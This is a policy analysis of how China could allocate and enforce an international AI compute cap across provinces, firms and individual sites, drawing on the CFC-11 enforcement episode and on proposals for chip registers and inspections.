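A compute quota would probably be divided by region only in part before it reached firms. If a cap forced China to switch machines off, Beijing would most likely approve the large computing centers itself, while the provinces divided a smaller pool and inspected the sites. A generous cap would make a simple division by province more likely. Both judgments are inferences from how China runs its computing centers and its other caps, because Beijing has never had a compute quota to divide.

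### Three designs over a year

Under province-first allocation, the NDRC would open bargaining in the autumn by asking each province how much computing power it had and needed, and the State Council would announce the 31 provincial shares in December. Provinces would divide their shares among cities by about February, and cities would divide theirs among computing centers. A center that wanted more in June would ask its city, which would ask the province. At the end of the year, the NDRC would compare each province's total with its share, and provincial leaders would answer for any excess.

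Provinces already assign computing targets and tasks to cities and government offices. Guangdong's computing plan of November 2026 gives the city of Shaoguan a target of 250 EFLOPS by 2027 and assigns roles to other cities. Huizhou, for example, is to explore connecting very large AI clusters directly to nuclear power. The plan also requires new facilities to meet conditions on energy efficiency, carbon emissions and overall benefit before they are admitted. Chongqing's plan of June 2026 names the municipal offices responsible for each task. Officials could turn such plans into quota documents by replacing the minimum targets with maximums, though cities would fight much harder over a maximum.

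Under firm-first allocation, companies would report their past use to MIIT or a new quota office in the autumn and receive their quotas in December. If ByteDance received 300 EFLOPS, it could run 200 in Inner Mongolia and 100 in Hebei, then move 50 between them in June, and would only have to report the change. The quota office couldn't handle an application from every small user, so start-ups and hospitals would rent from carriers and cloud companies that held quota, at prices those companies set.

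The third design attaches the quota to a site. An operator would apply for a permit to run, say, 20 EFLOPS at one address. The province would confirm that the site had land and power, and a central office would approve or refuse the permit. Provincial inspectors would check during the year that the machines matched the permit.

| | Province-first | Firm-first | Facility permits |
|---|---|---|---|
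| Who receives the quota | Provincial governments | Listed companies | Individual sites |
| Who chooses the location | Provinces and cities | The company | The central office, from applications |
| Who answers for an overrun | Provincial leaders | The company | The operator, and perhaps its inspectors |
| What happens if a center closes | The province reassigns its quota | The company uses it elsewhere | The central office reissues it, perhaps in another province |

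China already checks data centers' energy use in roughly the third way. Acting on a 2026 notice from MIIT, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission listed local companies for inspection, including operators of computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks. At 2.5 kilowatts a rack, an 800-rack facility has enough power for roughly 1,300 H100s, or 1.3 EFLOPS.

The number of permits would depend on how large a site had to be to need one. Koopmanschap and Barten list the computing speeds above which existing proposals would require licensing or monitoring. *A Narrow Path* sets the threshold at 10^17 FLOP per second, and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10^18. If China had 1,800 EFLOPS in total, at most 18,000 sites could exceed the lower threshold, and at most 1,800 could exceed the higher one.

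The real numbers would be much smaller. At the end of 2025, Jiangsu had 284 operating data centers and 65.5 EFLOPS of AI capacity, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That is an average of 0.23 EFLOPS each, so most would not need a permit under the higher line.

### The case for dividing by region

Chinese officials have divided energy, land and water targets by province, and a governor who has signed for a target is easier to hold responsible than several hundred companies. But officials also give companies quotas for refrigerants and rare earths, so precedent doesn't show which approach they would take with compute.

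Provinces have also published computing targets that Beijing could convert into shares, but these are a poor guide to need. *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, gives Guangdong's earlier goal of more than 40 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025. The province now wants more than 1,000 EFLOPS of AI capacity by 2028 and more than 2,500 by 2030, and hopes to reach 4,000, according to 第一财经's *广东：到2028年智算规模突破1000 EFlops（FP16）* (2026). Shanghai's plan for AI cloud computing aims for 200 EFLOPS by 2027. Shares based on the 2027 and 2028 targets would give Guangdong five times as much as Shanghai, partly because Guangdong wrote its plan 20 months later, after demand had soared.

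A better argument for regional division is that provinces and their cities control land, permits and much of the access to power. A province that got nothing from the arrangement could make it slow and expensive for a company to use its quota there. Competition between provinces weakens this threat for new centers. If Hebei delayed ByteDance's permits, Inner Mongolia would welcome the project. Provinces have more power over existing centers, because moving thousands of servers is expensive, and a tight cap would mostly affect those centers. Beijing would need local officials to help close some of them, which is a good reason to give provinces a role, but it doesn't show that they should decide which laboratory gets the remaining chips.

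Poorer regions would also demand a share. Leaders in Qinghai or Guangxi could argue that AI will shape growth for several decades, and that dividing the quota by present use would lock in the coast's lead. Beijing might well listen, since it moved land quotas inland for similar reasons and kept doing so despite the economic cost.

A poorer province could gain more from money than from compute. Many of its firms can rent machines elsewhere, and if it has few AI companies, it would lend out most of its share anyway. Beijing could sell some of the national quota to companies and send the proceeds to poorer provinces. Their leaders may still prefer a quota, because they could use it to attract companies and because a future finance minister could easily cut a cash payment.

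### The case against

A handful of companies use much of China's computing power, spread across many places. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's data-center capacity, and both it and Alibaba rent from many landlords. Everlyn and colleagues found that GDS and VNET, the two Chinese data-center landlords listed in the United States, had won barely a third of the two companies' orders since 2024. Under province-first allocation, each company would have to negotiate with every province where it rented space, and any of them could demand a local subsidiary or cheap services in return.

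This argument is weaker for the rest of the market. If ByteDance uses a fifth, others use four-fifths, including universities, factories and local software companies that no central office knows well. Provincial officials could probably judge their needs better. That suggests using different methods for large and small users.

The second objection to regional division is that small provincial shares could make it impossible to assemble enough chips in one place to train the largest models, even if the country had plenty of computing power overall. Only the biggest clusters would have this problem. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology says that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips with capacity in the EFLOPS range. At 1 PFLOPS per chip, that is 10 EFLOPS, which most provinces could fit into even a modest share.

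China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that Sugon, a Chinese server maker, showed a cluster ten times as large at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. It calls the cluster the first domestically produced supercluster of 100,000 chips.

Regional quotas would also work against Beijing's effort to create a national market, because a province with a fixed allowance would have a defensible reason to serve its own firms first. At present, a city that keeps outsiders from using its computing center can expect a complaint under the fair-competition rules. With a quota, it could respond that it was managing a scarce public resource.

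Beijing could forbid provinces to favor local firms when they assign quota, but local governments would do much of the checking themselves. Beijing has pursued a national market for years while dividing construction land by province, so that goal doesn't rule out regional compute quotas. 人民日报 (2026) reported that in July 2026 the State Council told officials to speed up the computing network and five other infrastructure networks according to the conditions of each place and industry. A governor could cite this instruction to argue for a provincial share.

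### An invented cap of 1,800 EFLOPS

Suppose a treaty limits China to 1,800 EFLOPS of 16-bit AI computing power, which is slightly less than the country actually had in March 2026 and 31 percent less than it had in September.

An equal split would give each of the 31 provinces about 58 EFLOPS. *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the Envision Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab is designed for 1 million PFLOPS from up to 1 million AI chips. That is about 1 PFLOPS per chip, close to an H100's 16-bit speed, though the report doesn't specify a number format. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would provide 100 EFLOPS, so no province could host one without borrowing quota from another. An equal split would be hardest on whoever had the best chips, because 100,000 slower chips like those in China Mobile's Hohhot center would provide only about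 34 EFLOPS and fit within one province's share.

An equal split would also clash with projects already under way. Henan, with nearly 100 million people, would get 58 EFLOPS, the same as Tibet, which has fewer than 4 million. A single center in Zhengzhou, Henan's capital, is to exceed 100 EFLOPS when complete, according to China Daily (2025).

Beijing would be more likely to use a formula. The next table divides the same cap in two ways, by existing AI capacity and by GDP in 2024. It includes Jiangsu as a rich coastal province with a clear province-wide figure, which is harder to establish for Guangdong.

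| Province | Share of national AI capacity | Quota by capacity | Share of GDP | Quota by GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 13.3% (summer 2026) | 240 EFLOPS | 2.0% | 35 EFLOPS |
| Shanghai | 7.5% (start of 2026) | 136 EFLOPS | 4.0% | 72 EFLOPS |
| Jiangsu | 4.1% (end of 2025) | 74 EFLOPS | 10.2% | 183 EFLOPS |
| Guangdong | At least 2% (autumn 2026) | At least 35 EFLOPS | 10.5% | 189 EFLOPS |

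Inner Mongolia would get almost seven times as much quota under the capacity formula as under the GDP formula. It had 326 EFLOPS of AI capacity in August, according to *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026). Even the capacity formula would leave 86 EFLOPS of this without quota, and the GDP formula would leave out nine-tenths of it.

Shanghai would also prefer the capacity formula. *Shanghai's AI Computing Power Hits 120,000P* (Zhu, 2026) reported that the city's AI capacity had passed 120 EFLOPS by late January. The city's computing network association puts Shanghai's share at about 8 percent, according to the China Securities Journal, slightly more than in the table. Shanghai and Inner Mongolia could therefore be allies in this dispute, although one is a rich coastal city and the other a sparsely populated inland region.

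Guangdong's position is less certain. The table counts only Shaoguan, which had 51 EFLOPS installed in October (吴 2026, *韶关上架智能算力达5.1万P，建成6个万卡集群*). Guangzhou and Shenzhen must add a good deal to that. The province would do better under the capacity formula only if it already had a total of more than about 270 EFLOPS. If it had less, it would want shares based on GDP, because it still has the largest economy of any Chinese province, according to 北大汇丰智库 (2026), a think tank at Peking University's HSBC Business School.

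### When the firm and the chips are in different provinces

Suppose a Shanghai laboratory rents 50 EFLOPS in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. If compute is counted where the machines are, the lab uses part of Inner Mongolia's share and none of Shanghai's. If it is counted where the lab is registered, the lab uses 50 of the 72 EFLOPS that Shanghai would get under the GDP formula, leaving 22 for all other users in the city.

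Beijing would have to choose one rule for the whole country. If both provinces counted the lab's machines, 50 EFLOPS of hardware would use up 100 EFLOPS of quota. If each province left the counting to the other, the machines would use up none, and China could exceed the cap while every province reported that it had complied.

The choice would change provincial totals a lot. Li and Yuan report that more than 60 percent of Inner Mongolia's computing capacity serves Beijing. If officials based shares on where the users were, at least 144 of Inner Mongolia's 240 EFLOPS in the capacity column would move to Beijing, leaving Inner Mongolia with fewer than 100. Inner Mongolia would still supply the land and electricity for all the machines.

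Counting machines where they are located makes inspection easier, but it could let inland officials cut off compute that coastal companies depend on. Shanghai's plan calls for stable partnerships with computing suppliers in central and western China, which would be less reliable if a western province could take back quota for its own firms. Counting compute where the company using it is registered would protect coastal companies from this, but it would also give companies an incentive to set up a subsidiary in whichever province had quota to spare.

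Trade between provinces could solve much of the problem. Under the GDP formula, Inner Mongolia would have 291 EFLOPS of machines without quota, while Guangdong and Jiangsu might have more quota than their machines could use. Inner Mongolia could buy their spare quota to keep its centers running. At an invented price of 10 million yuan per EFLOPS a year, covering all 291 EFLOPS would cost 2.91 billion yuan. Under the capacity formula, it would need to buy only 86 EFLOPS, for 860 million yuan.

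If provinces could trade quota freely, the initial division would mostly affect who got paid, and the machines that ran would tend to be the cheapest and most useful ones, wherever they were. Economists make the same argument about tradable pollution permits. But it assumes that provincial leaders care about the price, and a governor who hoped to attract an AI company next year might refuse to lend idle quota at any reasonable price. Beijing has also been cautious about letting provinces trade water and land quotas.

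Without trade, the GDP formula would be very wasteful. Owners would have to switch off servers in Inner Mongolia while Guangdong and Jiangsu installed more, or truck them across the country to places where electricity costs more.

### The date of the count

Any formula based on existing capacity needs a date on which to count it. If that date is in the future, provinces can add capacity beforehand to get more quota. Suppose China is on course to have 3,000 EFLOPS on the day of the count and the cap is 1,800. Each province would get 0.6 EFLOPS of quota for every EFLOPS installed. A province that added 10 EFLOPS just before the count would gain nearly 6 EFLOPS of quota, mostly at the expense of other provinces.

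If every province built 50 percent more, no province's share would change. The country would have 4,500 EFLOPS instead of 3,000 and would have to switch off 60 percent of its capacity instead of 40 percent. A province could also raise its share without building, by paying operators elsewhere to move their chips there before the count.

Dividing the quota by capacity at a past date would prevent this. One possible date is March 31, 2025, which the national survey that year used, though Shanghai's survey notice covered planned centers as well as finished ones. Growth figures imply that China had about 750 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the time. More than 70 percent of the capacity in place in September 2026 was added later, so the owners of those newer chips would have no claim. Including planned centers would help some of those owners, but it would also reward cities for projects they never built.

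A few months could make a large difference. The National Data Administration reported 780 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity in August 2025 (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally*, 2025) and 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of that year (CCPIT, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). Some of that increase may come from better counting.

Guizhou would want shares to be based on computing power at the end of 2025. Its computing power nearly tripled that year to more than 150 EFLOPS, over 90 percent of it for AI, but it planned to reach only 190 EFLOPS in 2026, according to China Daily (2026). At the end of 2025 it had about 8.5 percent of the national total, which would give it 153 EFLOPS under the hypothetical cap. If it met its 2026 target exactly and the national total reached 3,000 EFLOPS by December 2026, it would get about 114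 EFLOPS, roughly a quarter less, even though its computing power had grown.

Shanghai would probably want an early date too. To keep its January share, it would have needed about 185 EFLOPS by July, close to its target for 2027. Hohhot would want a later date. 廉 reported in June that the city hoped to pass 400 EFLOPS by the end of 2026. It had 211 in early December, so it would gain from every month of delay if the planned machines arrived.

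Officials would also have to decide what counts as capacity. The Envision campus was complete in August 2026 and could eventually provide 1,000 EFLOPS, more than half of the invented cap. All of Inner Mongolia reported 326 EFLOPS that month, so most of the campus's chips could not have been running yet. If officials counted design capacity, this site alone would have a larger claim on the quota than most provinces.

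Negotiators could base each province's share on its capacity the day treaty talks became public, so that building in response to the announcement wouldn't count, though rumors would probably start earlier. Shares based on GDP or population would avoid a rush to build almost entirely, since a province can't double either in a year, but they ignore where the chips are. Beijing could start with capacity on a past date and move gradually toward another formula, which would give owners time to use up their old chips.

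### Which kind of cap would lead to which design

A cap on training alone would favor central control. A cap of 500 EFLOPS, for example, would be enough for 50 clusters of 10,000 fast chips, or five clusters of 100,000, and a central office could know every one of them. Shaoguan alone already has six clusters of 10,000 chips, according to 吴. An equal split among the provinces would give each about 16 EFLOPS, enough for one cluster of 10,000 fast chips but far too little for one of 100,000.

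A training cap would be hard to measure, because the same cluster can train a model at night and answer users' questions during the day. Reliable cryptographic proof of what a training run did does not yet exist, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Beijing would probably have to name the sites where large-scale training was legal and limit those, in effect issuing facility permits.

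A cap on all AI use would also cover hospital servers, university clusters and small city computing centers, and the central government would need help applying it to them. How the government divided the total would then depend mainly on how tight the cap was.

Under a tight cap like the hypothetical one, China would have to switch off almost 800 of the 2,592 EFLOPS it had in September. Beijing would probably not let 31 governors decide whether DeepSeek or ByteDance kept its machines. It already requires national approval for large new projects, so it could extend that power to existing centers. It might issue permits for 1,300 EFLOPS at large sites and divide the other 500 among the provinces, an average of 16 each. Each province's share would be enough for a 10,000-chip cluster or many small centers, and poorer regions would get some compute in return for cooperating.

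As a rough guess, a mixture of this kind has about a two-in-three chance under a tight cap on all use. The main uncertainty is which agency would be in charge, since the NDRC would favor provincial shares more than MIIT would. Beijing might also prefer provincial shares if it expected fierce resistance to closures, because it could then make governors decide who loses out.

A loose cap would remove most of these difficulties. If the limit were 5,000 EFLOPS, no province would have to close anything at first. Beijing could give each province a generous ceiling, or monitor only the national total and let companies build where they liked. Provincial ceilings would be the more natural choice, because they would impose little burden and fit into the five-year plans.

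A loose cap could soon become binding. If China kept adding about 136 EFLOPS a month, as it did in summer 2026, it would reach 5,000 EFLOPS by early 2028. Beijing might then want to move quota to a few leading laboratories, but provinces that had accepted a ceiling when it did not constrain them would by then regard their quota as their own.

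## Could China keep its provinces within a treaty cap?

China could probably keep its largest computing centers within a treaty cap if central officials counted the chips directly. Provincial totals would be a poor substitute. Small centers would be much harder to control. The closest precedent is CFC-11, a banned gas that Chinese factories made and used illegally for years until foreign scientists detected it in the air.

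### A banned gas in Shandong and Hebei

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to cool refrigerators and expand insulating foam. It destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol, the treaty behind China's refrigerant quotas, required countries to stop making it by 2010. In May 2018 an American-led team reported that world emissions had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2013 than before. Yet countries had reported almost no production since 2006, according to Yang (2024), *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*.

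Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China using readings from stations on islands in South Korea and Japan. They used four atmospheric models to work out which emissions would best explain the readings, and all four showed the largest increases in Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The models could not locate the sources more precisely than by province. Large parts of the world have no nearby stations, so the source of the remaining emissions is unclear.

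China's environment ministry disputed the result. Foam releases only about a tenth of its CFC-11 early on, so 7,000 tonnes of emissions implied that factories were using about 70,000 tonnes a year. China's yearly quota for the main legal alternative was just over 60,000 tonnes. Hu Jianxin, a Peking University professor, asked who could be using so much illegal gas, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). But the treaty's technical experts put illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, Cooling Post reported, so the 70,000-tonne figure may have been about right.

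Companies had a financial incentive to use CFC-11 illegally. One company representative said it cost 1,000 yuan a tonne less than the alternative, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*, and fines started at 5,000 yuan. In the first Chinese prosecution for using the gas, a company that had used 850 tonnes over three years lost 2.1 million yuan in fines and confiscated profits, and an employee went to prison for 10 months, according to EIA's *China’s first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. At that price difference, the company saved about 850,000 yuan by using CFC-11. Leaving aside the prison term, cheating would have paid if the chance of getting caught was below about 40 percent.

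### What local officials did

Eighteen foam makers in ten provinces told undercover investigators from the campaign group EIA that they used the gas, according to EIA's *Blowing It* (2018). A representative of one factory said local environmental officers phoned before municipal inspections and told the factory to shut down. EIA's climate campaign leader, Avipsa Mahapatra, said people at other businesses had boasted of similar calls, according to Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*.

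These accounts suggest that some local officials protected illegal factories, but they don't show how common this was. They come from people trying to sell a banned product, who had reason to reassure a buyer.

Beijing can't blame the whole failure on provinces hiding information, because other local officials exposed the problem. In 2015 local inspectors found that a single Shandong company had made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 in less than a year. In 2017 Shao Changying, who headed compliance at Shandong's environmental protection office, wrote in a trade journal that many companies in the province had illegally bought or used CFC-11. The foreign scientists published their findings a year later. Yet in May 2019 the ministry's spokesman said that investigations had found no large-scale illegal use in foam.

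Provincial quotas were not to blame either, because the ministry gave its quotas for ozone-depleting gases directly to companies. Yang explains that about 50 producers worked under strict quotas and frequent inspections, while the foam industry consisted of many small firms that were too expensive to supervise as closely. Allocating compute to firms first could leave a similar gap if the quotas covered ByteDance and China Mobile but not the owners of small clusters.

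### How Beijing responded

Between August and October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies across China and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, according to UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). In 2018 and 2019 the authorities also found three illegal plants, one in Liaoning and two in Henan, and seized about 43 tonnes of CFC-11. None of the plants was in Shandong or Hebei, and they were far too small to explain the estimated production. The list of enforcement actions that China sent to the treaty's members includes arrests of suspects but no punishment of officials.

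The ministry used central staff more heavily in 2019. It sent officers to 11 provinces to inspect 656 companies together with local staff. It also tightened control of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 companies in China produced it as a by-product. The ministry stationed teams at all 16 in two-week shifts and ordered the companies to install meters that reported their output online. Feng writes in *Ozone-depleting substances test China’s commitment to global treaty* that Hu had recommended controlling this chemical in 2018.

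Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions averaged 7,200 tonnes a year in 2008–2012, rose to about 15,000 during the illegal surge, and fell to about 5,000 in 2019. Yang credits the inspections, but they may not explain the whole decline. Emissions of two related gases, including carbon tetrachloride, fell one to two years earlier, which suggests illegal production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Beijing's wider campaign against air pollution may have closed some of the workshops before anyone was looking for CFC-11.

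Either way, the surge lasted about five years. A similar delay in detecting excess compute would be much more serious, because China's AI capacity more than doubled in the year to September 2026.

### China would answer for its provinces

According to Yang, China's quick response helped it avoid a penalty and a formal finding against it. It could not have escaped responsibility by blaming Shandong. Under the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, whether the organ belongs to the central government or a regional one. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also bars a country from using its domestic law to excuse a breach.

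The International Court of Justice applied this principle to the United States in 1999. Germany had asked the court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The court ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution and said that Arizona's governor had to act in line with US obligations. Arizona executed LaGrand anyway, and in 2001 the court ruled that the United States had violated the order.

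A private company's actions do not automatically count as the state's. But if China promised to keep its total compute below 1,800 EFLOPS, unreported chips in a private warehouse could put it in breach even if no official knew about them. Beijing could make governors or companies responsible at home, but other countries would still hold China to the cap.

### Why chips are harder to detect

Foreign scientists could measure CFC-11 without entering China because the wind carried it to them. AI chips release nothing comparable, so outsiders have to look for the buildings, cooling equipment and power connections that large groups of chips need.

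Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100s. Satellites are less reliable at finding smaller sites, which could still provide several EFLOPS. Epoch AI's public catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Governments have spies and better satellites, so they would find more, but small centers look like ordinary buildings and employ few people who might report a violation.

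Small sites matter because developers may be able to spread one training run across several of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that progress in this technique could require monitoring even fairly small data centers. Provincial totals would not reveal such a run, because five provinces could each stay within their shares while machines in all five trained the same prohibited model.

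Small errors in provincial totals could also add up. Suppose all 31 provinces reported 3 percent less capacity than they had, a gap too small to make any single report look suspicious, and their reports totaled exactly 1,800 EFLOPS. The country would have about 1,856 EFLOPS, and the excess would equal more than 50,000 H100s.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of hoping to find secret data centers. This resembles China's control of carbon tetrachloride, since few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. In China that would be a large search, covering more than 2,500 EFLOPS of existing capacity, including smuggled chips that may not appear in any manufacturer's records of sales to China.

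### What inspectors would need

The three ways of dividing a quota would produce different records, and some would be much easier to check.

| | Provincial totals | Company accounts | Register of sites and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors receive | 31 figures | Each company's purchases, leases and chip counts | Each site's address, power supply and list of chips |
| How they could check it | Ask for the site records behind each figure | Compare accounts with those of suppliers and landlords | Visit a sample of sites and count |
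| What they could easily miss | Sites that a province left out | Small owners that don't have to report | Sites that nobody registered |

Inspectors can do little with a provincial total unless they also have the records behind it. If Jiangsu reported 65 EFLOPS, they would need a list of its 284 data centers to check the figure. Company accounts are easier to check because a second company usually has a matching record. If ByteDance reported 20,000 chips at a rented site, its landlord should have a lease and a power bill consistent with that number. But the rules would have to specify whether the owner or the tenant reports the chips.

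With a register, inspectors could learn a lot from a few visits. Suppose it listed 1,000 sites, 50 of which had more chips than they declared. Inspectors who visited 50 sites at random would have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only five sites had undeclared chips, the chance would fall to about 23 percent, so inspectors would also have to visit the biggest sites regularly and follow up tips. Random visits would never find an unregistered site, so inspectors would also need to compare the register with chip sales and electricity records.

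Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. China could keep such a register however it divided the quota. Beijing could, for example, give shares to provinces and still require every site to report directly to a central office. Its 2025 survey of computing power already collected chip counts from individual facilities, at least in Shanghai.

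Counting chips would be enough for a cap on hardware, but a cap on training would also require inspectors to know what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers keep records of their chips' work, and that inspectors rerun some of that work to check the records. Both countries would have to trust the computers used for checking, and most of the methods they discuss need years of development. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about low-tech methods such as counting chips in person, installing cameras and interviewing staff, which could start sooner if China let inspectors in.

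### The incentive to misreport

If shares depended on existing capacity, provincial officials would have reason to report as many chips as possible before the quota was divided. Once their province had its share, they would have reason to report fewer, so that it could keep building. A register of individual chips would make this harder, because officials would have to explain where the missing chips had gone.

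Inner Mongolia, which reports more AI capacity than any other province, has a poor record with statistics. In January 2018 its government admitted that about 40 percent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. Officials wanted to look productive then, but under a cap they would want to underreport their AI capacity.

There is good evidence that local governments also underreport what Beijing wants them to limit. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared air-pollution readings from just before and after Chinese cities switched to automatic monitors, which made the readings harder to manipulate. The air itself should have been much the same, but reported levels of PM10, a common measure of dust and soot, jumped by 35 percent and stayed higher.

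This result supports taking measurement away from the people it is used to judge. To measure compute, Beijing could combine direct reports from data centers with power bills and manufacturers' sales records. Two centrally controlled companies run most of the country's power grid, so a provincial leader would have trouble changing their figures. Western Inner Mongolia is an exception, because its separate grid belongs to a company owned by the regional government.

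### Independent regulators or central inspectors?

*A Narrow Path* calls for each country to have an AI regulator independent enough of politics to shut down a dangerous project. China is unlikely to create one. Its regulators work under the Communist Party, and their local branches also depend on local governments that want growth and investment. A city might protect a successful AI company, such as iFlytek in Anhui, by delaying an inspection or accepting doubtful paperwork. The plan also partly relies on companies policing themselves, which is risky when their compliance staff can't overrule managers.

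These are reasons to change the plan's enforcement methods for China, but they don't show that a treaty would fail. Chinese regulators can be competent and open to outside checks without being independent. In civil nuclear power, for example, they work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. This precedent is limited, because China has nuclear weapons and the agency therefore inspects only the civilian facilities that China offers. Inspectors under a compute treaty would need access to sites that China had not chosen.

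China could more realistically check its provinces with central inspection teams than with an independent regulator. At the end of 2015, Beijing began sending such teams to investigate pollution. Current or recently retired officials of ministerial rank led them, which helped because a provincial governor has the same rank as a minister. The teams spent about a month in each province, took complaints from the public and passed evidence to the authorities that discipline officials. By the end of 2017 they had covered all 31 provinces, and about 18,000 officials had faced punishment or other formal accountability measures.

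A month-long visit suits polluting factories better than data centers, because owners can add chips after the inspectors leave. Inspectors would need to return often or keep receiving data from the site. The ministry's continuous presence at the 16 carbon tetrachloride producers is a better model for the largest computing centers, though stationing people at hundreds of sites would be expensive.

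Beijing has severely punished at least one official who protected a large computing operation. Xiao Yi, the former Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi, had supported a cryptocurrency company that had more than 160,000 machines. From 2017 to 2020 the company used about a tenth of the city's electricity. According to state media, Xiao had officials falsify reports to hide what it was doing. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The sentence would frighten other officials, but the company had already operated for years, even though its power use should have been easy to notice.

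China's 2021 national ban on cryptocurrency mining had mixed results. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing fell to zero that July but returned to about a fifth by January 2022. The estimate relies on partial data from mining groups and may be fairly inaccurate. Bitcoin machines are easier to scatter than the big clusters that train AI models, but a cap on all AI use would also cover many small groups of chips and could be similarly hard to enforce.

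Companies that obey the rules could help enforce them. After the CFC-11 scandal, ten refrigerant makers set up a hotline and offered 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production, sales or use. AI companies that had paid for quota, or gone without chips, would have a similar reason to report competitors that cheated. Employees who reported a site protected by their own city government would take a much greater risk.

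All of these methods assume that Beijing wants to enforce the cap. If its leaders decided to break the treaty to gain more AI capacity, they could tell their inspectors to ignore certain sites, and provincial compliance would no longer matter much. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the United States and China each verify the agreement independently, using their own intelligence as well as shared inspections. China would have to accept American scrutiny of individual data centers, a much larger concession than publishing 31 provincial totals.
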